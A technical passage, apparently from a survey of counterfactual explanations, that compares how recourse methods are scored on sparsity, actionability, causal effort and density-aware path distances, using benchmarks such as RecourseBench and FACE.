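RecourseBench, published in June 2026, shows how far count and distance can diverge. Ahmed and colleagues ran its 27 methods on four data sets: Adult, COMPAS, Boston Housing and Credit (loan defaults). They used most methods to explain a linear model and a small neural network, and separately ran two that need other kinds of model. This produced roughly 200 combinations of method, model and data set, each tested on up to 50 people drawn at random from those with an unfavourable prediction. Ahmed and colleagues mostly kept the settings from each method's original publication or code, because tuning all 27 would have taken too much computing time.

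The table gives the average number of encoded columns that three of the methods changed on the linear model, followed by the average L2 distance.

| Data set | Encoded columns | Wachter | PROBE | CoGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7 | 1.00 at 0.162 | 7.00 at 0.375 | 1.00 at 0.169 |
| Credit | 20 | 7.72 at 0.128 | 20.00 at 0.199 | 1.00 at 0.331 |
| Boston Housing | 21 | 9.84 at 0.284 | 21.00 at 0.328 | 1.58 at 0.621 |
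| Adult | 51 | 4.00 at 0.084 | 51.00 at 0.268 | 1.12 at 0.437 |

PROBE and CoGS succeeded for everyone in these tests. The Wachter method succeeded for 98% of people on Boston Housing and only 68% on Adult, so its short distances on Adult may partly reflect easier cases.

On Credit, 22 methods returned results for the linear model. The Wachter method came first on distance and PROBE second, but PROBE changed every column and so tied for last on the number of columns changed. CoGS changed only one column and came fourth on distance. The two scores conflict here as they did for profiles A and B, but the trade-off is not strict, since CFVAE did badly on both, with 12.82 columns changed at a distance of 2.137. On COMPAS, the Wachter method and CoGS each changed one column and had almost the same distance, so the choice of score hardly affects how those two compare.

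Most of PROBE's changes on Credit must be small. Every feature that moves by more than $\tau$ adds more than $\tau^2$ to the squared L2 distance, so the number of such features is less than $(d_2/\tau)^2$. At most three columns can have moved by more than 0.1 for a person at PROBE's average distance of 0.199, and at most one for a person at the Wachter method's average of 0.128. A tolerance of 0.1 is large, equal to 10,000 of income in the loan example, but with it the Wachter method's count for that person would be no higher than CoGS's. The gap between 7.72 columns and one therefore depends heavily on counting very small movements.

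Ahmed and colleagues comment that altering every feature would overwhelm a person. It can also produce values that no real person could have, as in the Adult results. Four methods (PROBE, ROAR, RBR and ClaPROAR) changed all 51 columns for every person they succeeded with, at average distances between 0.164 and 0.268. Many of these columns are categories stored as 0 or 1, and fully switching even one of them would make the distance at least 1. Most of the category columns must therefore have moved by a fraction, perhaps from 0 to 0.02. All four methods had a validity of 100%, but rounding would undo those fractional changes and might undo some of the approvals too, which would lower that figure.

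The sparsity results also need more caution than the others. When Ahmed and colleagues checked their software against each method's published results, the sparsity figures for Growing Spheres and CFRL differed substantially. They also repeated the COMPAS tests with four random samples of people and reported only minor variation, but they did this only for validity and distance, not sparsity. Even for distance, DiCE's average on the linear model was 1.245 across the four samples, with a standard deviation of 0.079, compared with 0.348 in the main results. That sampling variation is too small to explain the gap, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

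### Did the fixed features move?

The full counts also seem to conflict with the benchmark's rules. Ahmed and colleagues report treating age group, race and sex as immutable on COMPAS, sex and age group on Credit, and sex and age on Adult. Yet on the linear model, PROBE, ROAR, RBR and ClaPROAR changed all 7 columns on COMPAS, all 20 on Credit and all 51 on Adult. If those totals include the immutable features, the four methods changed them.

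Ahmed and colleagues list both immutable and changeable attributes when they describe the COMPAS data, then give seven as the number of encoded features, which suggests that the total includes both. But in their discussion they call all seven features "actionable", so the totals might leave the immutable ones out.

Another possibility is that only some methods received the restrictions. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) describes an experiment that gave the list of immutable features only to methods able to handle it. Ahmed and colleagues do not say they did this. Numerical error could also contribute, since without a tolerance a fixed column that shifts by a millionth counts as changed.

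Boston Housing offers a partial comparison because every feature in that data set could change. The same four methods changed all 21 columns there too, so their counts are no evidence that the restrictions on the other three data sets had any effect. However, the counts would look the same if the totals excluded the immutable features.

The paper and its appendix do not establish whether the four methods changed immutable features. The appendix mentions such features only for two other methods: CFRL, where the reproduced result was close to the original, and FeatureTweak, which did not change them in a test on three artificial cases. CHARM Lab's *recourse_benchmarks*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same software, includes a measure of constraint violations, but the published tables do not report it. Running that measure on the saved counterfactuals would probably settle the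 question.

### Reporting the distribution

Even a correct average can hide large differences between people. Suppose one method changes three features for everybody, while another changes one feature for 80% of people and 11 for the other 20%. Both average three, but the second method gives most people a shorter explanation and the rest a nearly useless one.

Keane and colleagues, who surveyed 100 counterfactual methods, propose reporting how often a method changes one feature, two features and so on. They consider the range from one to five the most informative, and would regard a method as questionable if most of its counterfactuals changed more than four. They also want researchers to report the share of test cases that receive a "good" counterfactual, with three changes or fewer as a rough definition. For a general limit of $k$ changes, this can be written as

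$$G_k = \frac{\text{number of people given a valid counterfactual with at most } k \text{ changes}}{\text{number of people tested}}.$$

In the invented example, $G_3$ is 100% for the first method and 80% for the second, while $G_2$ is 0% for the first and 80% for the second. Which method ranks higher depends on the limit $k$, and there is little evidence about which limit suits people best. Reporting $G_k$ for every $k$ from one to five avoids having to choose a limit and adds only a few columns to a table.

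This score also handles failures better than an average does, because people who receive no counterfactual stay in the denominator. In RecourseBench, CEMSP and CoGS both changed an average of exactly 1.00 features on COMPAS with the linear model. But CEMSP succeeded for only 58% of people and CoGS for all of them, so their $G_1$ scores are 58% and 100%.

Readers can rarely do this calculation from published averages. An average of exactly 1 means that everyone had one change, but the Wachter method's average of 7.72 on Credit could mean that everyone had seven or eight changes, or that some explanations had very few and others very many. Keane and colleagues made their proposal in 2021, but the main tables in RecourseBench still give only the average.

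### Equal counts, different features

A full distribution still doesn't show which features change. Brughmans and colleagues compared ten counterfactual methods and two other explanation techniques, SHAP and Anchors, on 40 data sets. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each data set and explained 200 predictions from each model with each technique, producing 192,000 explanations.

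In one example, the model predicts that a 26-year-old woman in the Adult data earns less than $50,000. SEDC and the version of NICE that optimises plausibility each change six of her 14 features. SEDC changes her marital status, family relationship, sex, age and two measures of education. NICE changes her race, age, country of origin, working hours, capital gains and a statistical weight from the census. The two explanations are equally sparse, but age is the only feature both change. Another version of NICE, which optimises sparsity, changes only her capital gains.

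To measure such differences, Brughmans and colleagues write $E_a$ for the set of features that method $a$ changes and calculate

$$\text{disagreement of } a \text{ with } b = \frac{|E_a \setminus E_b|}{|E_a|},$$

the share of $a$'s features that $b$ leaves alone. In the example this is five out of six, or 83%, in both directions.

For the neural network, DiCE changed 32.4% of features on average and the plausibility version of NICE changed 30.1%, so their sparsity was almost equal. But they often changed different features. On average, NICE left alone 51.8% of the features that DiCE changed, and DiCE left alone 65.3% of those that NICE changed. If DiCE had selected the same number of features at random, it would have missed about 67.6% of NICE's, so by this measure the overlap was barely greater than chance.

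Methods that change similar numbers of features sometimes change mostly the same ones. The versions of NICE that optimise proximity and sparsity, which share an algorithm and have closely related objectives, changed 14.9% and 13.9% of features. Their disagreement was only 10.7% in one direction and 7% in the other. The overall level of disagreement was similar for the neural network and the random forest, but it varied greatly with the data set and the type of method.

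Whoever chooses the counterfactual method has considerable power over which features an explanation mentions. Across the ten methods, on average 99.6% of a data set's features were missing from at least one explanation of a given decision. A lender whose model relies on sex could therefore almost always find a valid explanation that does not mention it. Including a chosen feature was harder, since on average about 62% of features appeared in at least one explanation for the random forest and 63% for the neural network. For the neural network, this share was about 36% among methods that optimise only proximity or sparsity, against 59% among those that also consider plausibility, largely because the first group changes fewer features.

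Each of these explanations is correct, because the change it describes would alter the model's decision. Brughmans and colleagues therefore argue that organisations should disclose which method they used, what it optimises and how they selected the explanation. A sparsity score cannot replace that disclosure, because an explanation based on sex and one based on income would get the same score.

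## Measuring whether a person could make the change

Of the four profiles in the loan example, D is the nearest under both range-scaled L1 (0.14) and L2 (0.108). But the applicant cannot reach D, because it has no credit history and the applicant's two years of history cannot shrink. A rule against lowering credit history removes D, and the nearest profile becomes A under L1 (0.15) or B under L2 (0.112), so the rule adds very little distance in this case.

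Actionability scores are meant to catch such cases, but researchers use "actionability" for at least four separate requirements, and a profile can meet some and fail others.

### From fixed features to personal limits

The simplest requirement is that immutable features, such as race, stay fixed, so $x'_j = x_j$ for every feature $j$ on a list. Many papers also restrict direction, so that age or credit history may rise but not fall ($x'_j \geq x_j$). Anyone who knows the data can write such lists, but the lists differ. Ahmed and colleagues hold age fixed on the Adult income data, whereas *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) only forbids it to fall, so a profile that adds three years to someone's age breaks the first rule but not the second. Both choices are defensible, since people can't choose to be older but do age as they wait.

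Some features also have to change together. Němeček and colleagues require age to rise on the Adult data whenever education rises. On German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants, longer residence or longer employment must come with greater age. Their method, LiCE, passes these rules to a solver. It represents each numerical change as two non-negative numbers, a decrease and an increase, and keeps age from falling by setting its decrease to zero. To link education to age, it uses an on/off variable that turns on when education rises and then requires age to rise too. The rule doesn't specify how much age must rise, so a profile that goes from a school diploma to a doctorate in one year satisfies it.

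Profile B requires one more year of credit history, so the applicant has to wait a year. If the lender also records age, profile B must list the applicant as a year older, and the model has to approve the applicant at that age.

Two applicants with identical records may differ in whether they can work longer hours, because one of them looks after a parent. The lender's data do not contain that fact, so someone has to ask. An applicant's willingness to make a change is even harder to establish, since someone might be able to sell a car but decide not to.

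### Two scores

The usual score is the share of outputs that break no rule. Němeček and colleagues calculate it over everyone tested:

$$\text{actionable share} = \frac{\text{number of people given a valid counterfactual that breaks no rule}}{\text{number of people tested}}.$$

Dividing instead by the number of valid counterfactuals would show how often those counterfactuals follow the rules. Methods can rank differently under the two versions.

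Either version depends on the list of rules, and a shorter list gives higher scores. On GiveMeSomeCredit (GMSC), a data set about borrowers, Němeček and colleagues fix only the number of dependants and don't allow age to fall, so a profile that erases the borrower's past late payments would pass. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data but treats late payments as something a person can't change directly, though they may change as a result of other actions.

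The other common score looks at the person's own list of changeable features. Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo (2024), in *Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, count how many of the changes fall on that list, and also express this as a percentage. If $E$ is the set of features changed and $U$ is the user's list, the two forms are

$$|E \cap U| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}.$$

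Suppose the loan applicant lists income and debt.

| Profile | Features changed | Changes on the list | Share on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| D | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The count ranks B and C above A only because they change more features, so it conflicts with sparsity. The share ranks A first. In their experiments, Suffian and colleagues accept a counterfactual as actionable if at least 30% of its changes are on the list. D would pass this test, but they also let the user set a permitted range for each feature, and D fails that check.

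### Actionable shares on three data sets

Němeček and colleagues trained small neural networks on Adult, German Credit and GMSC and drew 500 people from each data set. The table gives the percentage of those 500 for whom each method found a valid counterfactual, then the percentage whose counterfactual also obeyed the rules on fixed features and directions of change. MIO is their solver without the part that models how likely a profile is.

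| Method | Adult | German Credit | GMSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99.8 / 65.4 | 99.2 / 3.4 | 100 / 100 |
| CCHVAE | 13.4 / 9.0 | 11.6 / 9.6 | 84.8 / 21.2 |
| FACE (nearest neighbours) | 79.8 / 45.4 | 28.2 / 11.2 | 98.8 / 14.8 |
| PROPLACE | 79.8 / 54.8 | 28.2 / 9.6 | 98.8 / 34.2 |
| MIO | 100 / 100 | 99.4 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 |

On German Credit, DiCE found profiles that changed the model's decision for 496 people, but only 17 of those people got a profile that broke no rule. A benchmark that measured only validity, meaning whether the decision changes, would have ranked DiCE among the best methods.

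CCHVAE's figures are low for a different reason. It rarely found a valid counterfactual on German Credit, but 83% of those it found obeyed the rules, compared with 3% of DiCE's. On Adult, DiCE leads PROPLACE and CCHVAE when the share is calculated over all 500 people. Among valid counterfactuals only, the three are practically tied, with 69% of PROPLACE's obeying the rules, 67% of CCHVAE's and 66% of DiCE's.

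MIO scores near 100% because its solver excludes every profile that breaks a rule. The score therefore doesn't measure the quality of MIO's advice, but it does show that a counterfactual that obeyed the rules existed for almost everyone. LiCE, which adds a minimum likelihood in one version, had lower coverage on two data sets when it ran out of time, but every counterfactual it returned obeyed the rules.

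Němeček and colleagues drew the 500 people from both classes, so some already had the favourable decision. For them, the counterfactual shows how to lose it. Such a counterfactual can be a good explanation, but it is odd to call it actionable.

### Did the methods know the rules?

A method can have a low actionable share because it searches badly within the constraints or because nobody gave it the constraints. Němeček and colleagues write that they enforced the constraints wherever a method could take them into account, but their paper doesn't state which ones they passed to DiCE. Elsewhere they describe DiCE as relying on the diversity of its suggestions, without constraints specific to the data. Suffian and colleagues, however, chose DiCE for their comparison because its software lets users set limits.

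On GMSC, DiCE changed an average of 6.5 of the 10 features but never changed the number of dependants. Random picking would leave any given feature unchanged only 35% of the time, so a restriction was probably in force. On German Credit, DiCE changed an average of 8.7 of the 20 features. Random picking would leave all three immutable features unchanged about 16% of the time, well above the 3.4% that DiCE achieved, so the restrictions seem not to have worked. GMSC has no categorical features and German Credit has many, which may be part of the reason. Without a breakdown by rule, the 3.4% is weak evidence of how DiCE performs when it is given the rules.

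Suffian and colleagues came closest to a direct test by running DiCE with and without the user's limits. They took 50 people from a bank loan data set and simulated five levels of flexibility, in which a numerical feature could move by 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its median absolute deviation. Averaged over the five levels, DiCE stayed within the limits for 13% of people when it wasn't given them and 68% when it was. Most of the gap on this score therefore came from the input rather than the search algorithm.

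However, the limits lowered the share of DiCE's counterfactuals that passed an outlier test, from 83% to 43%. Suffian and colleagues call a counterfactual feasible if it is valid, within the limits and not an outlier. With the limits, the feasible share of DiCE's counterfactuals rose from 12.8% to 43.2%. The researchers' own method, UFCE, reached 82.4% in the version that changes three features at once. The remaining difference does reflect the algorithms, but UFCE applies the outlier test during its search, so it has the usual advantage of being scored on a constraint it already enforces.

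The simulated users also had rather strange limits, because each numerical feature could only increase from its current value. In the loan example, this would rule out B, C and D, which all reduce debt, a change real applicants would presumably welcome.

### Changing a feature and acting on its cause

All these rules assess a finished profile. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that people take actions rather than choose profiles, and that those actions then change other features. Advice read straight off a counterfactual may therefore demand more than necessary or be infeasible.

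The equations that Budde and colleagues use to generate artificial loan data provide a small example. In the units of that data set, as long as income is positive,

$$\text{savings} = -4 + 1.5 \times \text{income} + u,$$

where $u$ stands for everything else that affects a person's savings, such as thrift. Take someone with an income of 4 and savings of 2, and an invented lender that approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 8.5. This applicant is 2.5 short.

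If the two features were independent, the smallest L2 change would raise each by 1.25, at a distance of 1.77. But raising income by 1 also raises savings by 1.5, and together these increases are enough. The applicant only has to raise their income, and by less than 1.25. The resulting profile, with an income of 5 and savings of 3.5, is at a distance of 1.80 from the start. A benchmark that scores L2 proximity would therefore rank the easier advice second.

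*Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) describes the calculation behind this in terms of three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses the applicant's record to find $u$, which is $2 - (-4 + 1.5 \times 4) = 0$. Action sets income to 5, whatever determined it before. Prediction then runs the equations again with the same $u$, which gives savings of $-4 + 7.5 + 0 = 3.5$. In general, with $F$ for the equations and $F_A$ for the equations after action $A$, the new profile and the search for the best action are

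$$x^{\text{SCF}} = F_A\bigl(F^{-1}(x)\bigr), \qquad \min_{A} \; \text{cost}(A; x) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; h(x^{\text{SCF}}) = \text{approve}.$$

SCF stands for structural counterfactual. The search covers every feasible action, including the one a counterfactual would suggest, so the action it finds never takes more effort than that one.

This affects the sparsity and distance scores too. Budde and colleagues train their method on a cost that counts only the features a person acts on. By that count, the pay rise has a cost of 1 and changes one feature, whereas comparing the two profiles gives an L2 distance of 1.80 and two changed features. Cost in a causal paper and proximity in a non-causal one are therefore different quantities, even when both use L2.

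A rule about profiles also cannot distinguish between two ways of reaching the same savings. Budde and colleagues point out that a person might be able to add to savings directly, for example by selling possessions, or only through a higher income. Someone with nothing to sell cannot act on savings directly, although their savings can still change if their income rises.

The main weakness of this approach is that the causal model may be wrong. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that researchers may learn the model from data by assuming that no hidden factor influences several features at once, and that this assumption can be unrealistic. Suppose that people from wealthy families tend to have both higher incomes and higher savings, and that an extra unit of income really adds only 0.5 to savings. The applicant who gets the recommended pay rise then reaches a total of only 7.5,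 and the lender refuses the loan again. The non-causal advice would still have worked if the applicant had managed both changes.

Ignoring causes can be risky, though. The applicant in Verma and colleagues' example failed because the advice didn't account for how changing jobs to earn more would reset their years in the job. A lender without a reliable causal model can at least include causal links this obvious.

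### When no allowed action exists

Sometimes no action within the rules changes the decision. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) proposes a way to find out. It takes the set $A(x)$ of all actions open to a person and builds the reachable set, which contains every profile those actions lead to:

$$R_A(x) = \{\, x + a \mid a \in A(x) \,\}.$$

The next step is to run the model on each profile in the set. If it approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it rejects all of them and the set is complete, the person has none. If the set is incomplete and contains no approved profile, the procedure abstains.

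Suppose the loan applicant can earn 30,000, 33,000 or 36,000, owe 20,000, 18,000 or 16,000, and have 2 or 3 years of credit history. That makes 18 reachable profiles. Profile B is one of them, so recourse exists. If the applicant instead lives on a fixed pension of 30,000, only six profiles remain, and none of A to D is among them. Querying the model on those six profiles determines whether this applicant has recourse.

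The procedure works for any kind of model because it needs only the model's decisions. A lender can also build the sets once and reuse them each time it retrains the model. However, the number of profiles multiplies with each added feature, and a continuous feature creates infinitely many, so checking profiles one by one suits features with a limited number of values.

A method that correctly gives no advice to a person with no recourse loses coverage, while one that suggests becoming younger keeps its perfect validity. Reachable sets make it possible to remove people with no recourse from the denominator, which Karimi and colleagues wanted for coverage in their survey but which heuristic search could not do. Němeček and colleagues report that a few people in German Credit had no actionable counterfactual, which is why MIO reaches only 99.4%, or 497 of 500 people.

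Other kinds of explanation can hide the fact that a person cannot change their prediction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) reports that a broad class of methods for explaining individual predictions sometimes gives explanations to consumers in this position. Such a consumer might read that income counted against them and try to raise it, although no change they could make would help.

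### Limits that differ between people

Budde and colleagues measured what happens when each person adds their own rules to those written by the lender or researcher. They distinguish hard limits, which are features a person cannot change, from soft limits, which are features a person would rather not change. Four of the seven features in their artificial loan data can in principle change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration.

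They compared a grid search with iCARMA, a neural network trained to recommend actions. The grid search uses the true causal equations and accepts a new profile only if it is at least as probable as the person's current one. iCARMA penalizes low-probability profiles but does not rule them out. The table shows the results as they reduced the number of features each person could change, choosing those features at random. Validity is the share of all the people asking for advice who would obtain approval by following it.

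| Features the person can change | Grid search: validity | Grid search without the probability rule: validity | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: share at least as probable as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | – | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | – | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 87.6% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With one changeable feature, the grid search found acceptable advice for only 22% of people, compared with 87.6% when the probability rule was removed. People with few options can usually get the loan, but only by changing one feature so much that their profile becomes unusual. Whether they have recourse therefore depends heavily on whether the new profile has to look typical, which is a separate question from whether they could achieve it.

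Budde and colleagues report that hard limits have little effect on cost. The average cost for the grid search rises from 0.057 with four changeable features to 0.077 with one. But the 0.077 average covers only the 22% of people for whom the search succeeded, and they probably needed smaller changes to begin with. Without the probability rule, the search succeeded for far more people and the average cost was 0.135.

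The pattern also appears in real data, though less strongly. On GMSC, iCARMA's validity was 88% when people could change all four permitted features and 75% when the number and choice of features were random.

For soft limits, people rank the features from easiest to hardest, and the method multiplies the cost of changing each one by a weight. If $s$ is the rank and $s_{\max}$ is the lowest rank the person gives, the weight is

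$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min}) \left( \frac{s-1}{s_{\max}-1} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

If four features have weights from 1 to 7, the weights are 1, 3, 5 and 7 when $\alpha = 1$, and about 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7 when $\alpha = 2$. Setting $\alpha = 2$ therefore penalises mainly the feature the person likes least.

When iCARMA ignored the rankings, it recommended that 85% of people change their least-preferred feature. With $\alpha = 1$, this share fell to 3%, but the share of profiles at least as probable as before also fell, from 89% to 53%. The grid search, which never lowers a profile's probability, reduced the share of people told to change their least-preferred feature from 61% to 44%, with no loss of validity. A ranking also cannot show that a feature is impossible to change. Someone who ranks savings last because they have no spare money may still receive advice to save.

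Budde and colleagues had no data on real preferences, so they drew all the limits and rankings at random or from invented patterns. To examine fairness, one pattern assigned each simulated person a race that had no effect on any other feature or on the loan decision, but did influence which two features the person could change. Gaps in cost and probability appeared between the racial groups. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same four features would have missed these gaps. Their size depends on the invented pattern, so the experiment shows only that such a disparity can stay hidden.

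Asking applicants for their real limits would take them some effort, but perhaps not much. Budde and colleagues cite a user study by Koh and colleagues, which found that letting people rule out changes or set ranges reduced frustration, while asking them to prioritise features increased mental effort. If so, the hard limits, which matter most for the results, are also easier to ask about than priorities. None of the scores described here measures whether people later act on the advice.

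### Explanation hacking

In *Explanation Hacking*, the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) question whether explanations should be actionable in the first place. They argue that the trend towards feasible, actionable explanations can lead to what they call explanation hacking, which undermines the ethical standing of these explanations. They want explanations of AI decisions to aim at understanding instead.

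Suppose the lender's model in the loan example also uses age, and would have approved the same applicant at 45 instead of 30. That is a valid counterfactual, and it may be the most important thing for the applicant to know. But a rule that age is immutable removes it, so the applicant hears only about income. Everything the lender says is true, yet the applicant is misled about why the model refused the loan. Brughmans and colleagues' results suggest that it would be easy to hide a feature this way, since almost any feature was absent from at least one valid explanation of a given decision.

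The choice of advice can also shift responsibility to the applicant. "Earn 15,000 more" implies that the applicant should fix the problem, even if the model is at fault. Budde and colleagues similarly warn that recourse can present structural disadvantages as individual failures.

One reply is that understanding a decision does not tell a person what to do next. Cheon and colleagues cite theoretical results on feature attribution methods such as SHAP, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Under certain conditions, these methods do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including whether a person has recourse. An applicant given only that kind of explanation would still lack usable advice, and finding out by trial and error is hardest for people with little money or time.

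The reply justifies giving advice, but not presenting that advice as the reason for a decision. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, whether or not the applicants can change them. A lender could run one search without actionability rules to explain the decision, and another with them to recommend a next step. Only the second search would then be scored on actionability. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's race would fail every test of actionability, but it would be the most useful one for an applicant who suspects discrimination.

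## Distances that depend on the density of the data

The distances covered so far compare the two end profiles without accounting for what lies between them. A short straight line from the applicant to an approved profile may cross combinations of income, debt and credit history that almost no real customer has. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants told to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills.

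Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a diagram of four valid counterfactuals. The nearest one and another well past the decision boundary both lie where there is hardly any data. The other two lie in well-populated regions. An empty gap separates the nearer of these two from the applicant, while a continuous band of real records leads to the farther one. Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the farther one. Checking density only at the end point, which the next section covers, would rule out the first two counterfactuals but could not separate the last two, because that requires a measure of the whole route.

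### The length of a path

Let $p$ be the density of the data and $\gamma$ a path from the applicant $x$ to the counterfactual $x'$. A density-aware distance multiplies each small step of the path by a price that depends on the density there, adds up the results, and takes the cheapest path:

$$L_f(\gamma) = \int_0^1 f\bigl(p(\gamma(t))\bigr)\,\|\gamma'(t)\|\,dt, \qquad d_f(x,x') = \min_{\gamma} L_f(\gamma).$$

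The term $\|\gamma'(t)\|\,dt$ is the Euclidean length of a small step, and $f$ is the weight per unit of length, which rises as the density falls. If $f$ is 1 everywhere, the shortest path is a straight line and the distance is ordinary L2. The length of each step is still Euclidean, so the choice of scale for income, debt and years matters as much as before.

A common choice is $f(p) = p^{-\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ makes sparse regions more expensive. Suppose there are only two routes to approval and neither can bend. Route one is 2 units long, with one unit at density 1 and one at density 0.1. Route two is 3 units long, all at density 1. Their lengths are

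$$L_1 = 1 + 0.1^{-\beta} = 1 + 10^{\beta}, \qquad L_2 = 3.$$

| $\beta$ | Route one | Route two | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | One |
| 0.25 | 2.78 | 3.00 | One |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.00 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 4.16 | 3.00 | Two |
| 1 | 11.00 | 3.00 | Two |

The order flips where $10^\beta = 2$, at a $\beta$ of about 0.30. $\beta$ sets how long a detour is worth making to avoid a sparse region. At $\beta = 1$, one unit of distance at density 0.1 counts as much as ten at density 1. That rate is not based on observations of anyone's effort.

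In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues use $f(p) = -\log p$ instead, which means the order of the routes can depend on the units of measurement. In the example, the logarithm of 1 is zero, so route two has a weighted length of 0 and route one has 2.30. If there are two features and both are recorded in units a tenth of the size, all unweighted lengths grow tenfold and all densities shrink a hundredfold. Route one then has a weighted length of 115 and route two has 138, so their order reverses although the people are the same. With $p^{-\beta}$, the same change of units multiplies both weighted lengths by the same factor and keeps their order. A density can also exceed 1, which makes $-\log p$ negative, and the standard shortest-path search does not allow negative weights.

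### The Fermat distance and its sample version

With $f(p) = p^{-\beta}$, the minimum path length is the Fermat distance. The name comes from Fermat's principle in optics, by which light takes the quickest path through materials that slow it by different amounts. In *Nonhomogeneous Euclidean First-Passage Percolation and Distance Learning*, Groisman, Jonckheere and Sapienza (2018) motivate this distance with data on a line in two equal groups, one centred at 0 with variance 1 and the other at 10 with variance 2. The point 5 is equally far from both centres, but they want it to count as nearer to 10 because the second group is more spread out.

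In practice nobody knows the true density, so Groisman and colleagues also define a version that needs only the records. A path hops from record to record, and the length of each hop is raised to a power $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(x, x') = \min_{(q_1,\dots,q_K)} \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \|q_{j+1} - q_j\|^{\alpha}, \qquad q_1 = x,\; q_K = x'.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, a direct jump is always shortest. At $\alpha = 2$, a single jump of length 2 counts as 4, while two hops of length 1 count as 2 in total. Short hops therefore give a smaller total, and they are only available where records lie close together.

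A rough calculation shows how this reproduces the integral. With $n$ records in $d$ dimensions, neighbours in a region of density $p$ are about $(np)^{-1/d}$ apart. Crossing a stretch of length $L$ takes about $L(np)^{1/d}$ hops, and each costs about $(np)^{-\alpha/d}$. The total is

$$L\,(np)^{-(\alpha-1)/d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha-1}{d}.$$

Groisman and colleagues prove that as the sample size $n$ grows, $n^\beta D_\alpha$ converges to a constant multiple of the Fermat distance. Here $\beta = (\alpha - 1)/d$, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the data vary, which can be smaller than the number of columns. The effect of a given $\alpha$ therefore depends on $d$. An $\alpha$ of 3 gives $\beta = 1$ in two dimensions but only 0.1 in twenty.

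They also show that, with high probability, the best path uses only hops to near neighbours, so the search rarely needs to consider every hop. The number of neighbours to check grows with the logarithm of the sample size. In *Fermat Distances*, García Trillos, Little and colleagues (2023) take the $\alpha$-th root of the sum, which doesn't change which profile is nearest. They prove how quickly the sample version converges over short distances, at a rate that depends on both the dimension and the exponent.

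### Sample size and the number of features

Convergence in theory can be very slow in practice. In *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching*, Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues (2025) tested convergence on five two-dimensional distributions whose densities they knew exactly. They found paths between 1,000 random pairs of points and compared each path's true length with the length of the shortest possible path. The paths from powered hops improved extremely slowly as the sample grew, even for a standard normal distribution.

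Weighting the links of the same neighbour graph with the true density made the paths converge quickly, so the problem was the density estimate implied by the gaps between neighbours. A normalizing flow, a neural network that learns the density by reshaping a simple distribution, did almost as well as the true density.

In the two-route example, if an estimator puts the density of the sparse stretch at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the order of the routes flips at a $\beta$ of 0.23 instead of 0.30. At $\beta = 0.25$, this error changes which route is shorter.

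Another problem is that, with many features, the shortest path between two ordinary people makes a sharp detour towards the average person and back out again. In a standard normal distribution with $D$ features, a typical person is about $\sqrt{D}$ from the average, and the density at that distance is $e^{-D/2}$ times its value at the centre. With $\beta = 1$, a step there therefore counts as $e^{D/2}$ times as long as the same step at the centre. That factor is 2.7 for two features and about 22,000 for twenty.

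For a loan applicant, this would mean becoming nearly average in everything before moving on to the approved profile. The density is highest at the centre, where every feature is average, but the region around it is so small that, with twenty features, only about 3 people in 10,000 are within half the typical distance of the centre.

Sorrenson and colleagues propose setting $\beta = 1/D$. The weighting factor then becomes $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.65, whatever the number of features. If the data vary in all $D$ dimensions, this corresponds to $\alpha = 2$ in the sample version, which squares the length of each hop. The rescaling also makes the shortest paths straighter, so the distance behaves more like the Euclidean distance it was meant to improve on.

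With or without the rescaling, however, every graph method that Sorrenson and colleagues tried on 200,000 samples from a normal distribution got rapidly worse as they raised the number of dimensions to 25. Too few samples lie near the ideal path, so the best available route zigzags. A method that smooths the path, using a learned estimate of the direction in which density rises, deteriorated much less. But these were artificial data, and lenders' data sets often have more than 25 encoded columns.

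### FACE, step by step

FACE, short for Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations, searches for a path through the records of real people. In the version that uses a density estimator $\hat p$, the procedure is:

1. Treat every record in the training data as a node, and link two records if the distance between them is at most $\epsilon$.
2. Remove each link that would require a forbidden change, such as a change of sex or a fall in age.
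3. Give every remaining link between records $x_i$ and $x_j$ the weight
$$w_{ij} = f\!\left(\hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right)\right) \|x_i - x_j\|.$$
4. Mark as possible destinations the records that the model approves with at least a chosen confidence and that lie where the density is above a chosen minimum.
5. Run Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search, from the applicant to these destinations, and return the cheapest path.

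The printed pseudocode removes a link only if it is both too long and permitted, which must be a mistake. Two other versions replace the density estimator with an estimate based on the distances between neighbours.

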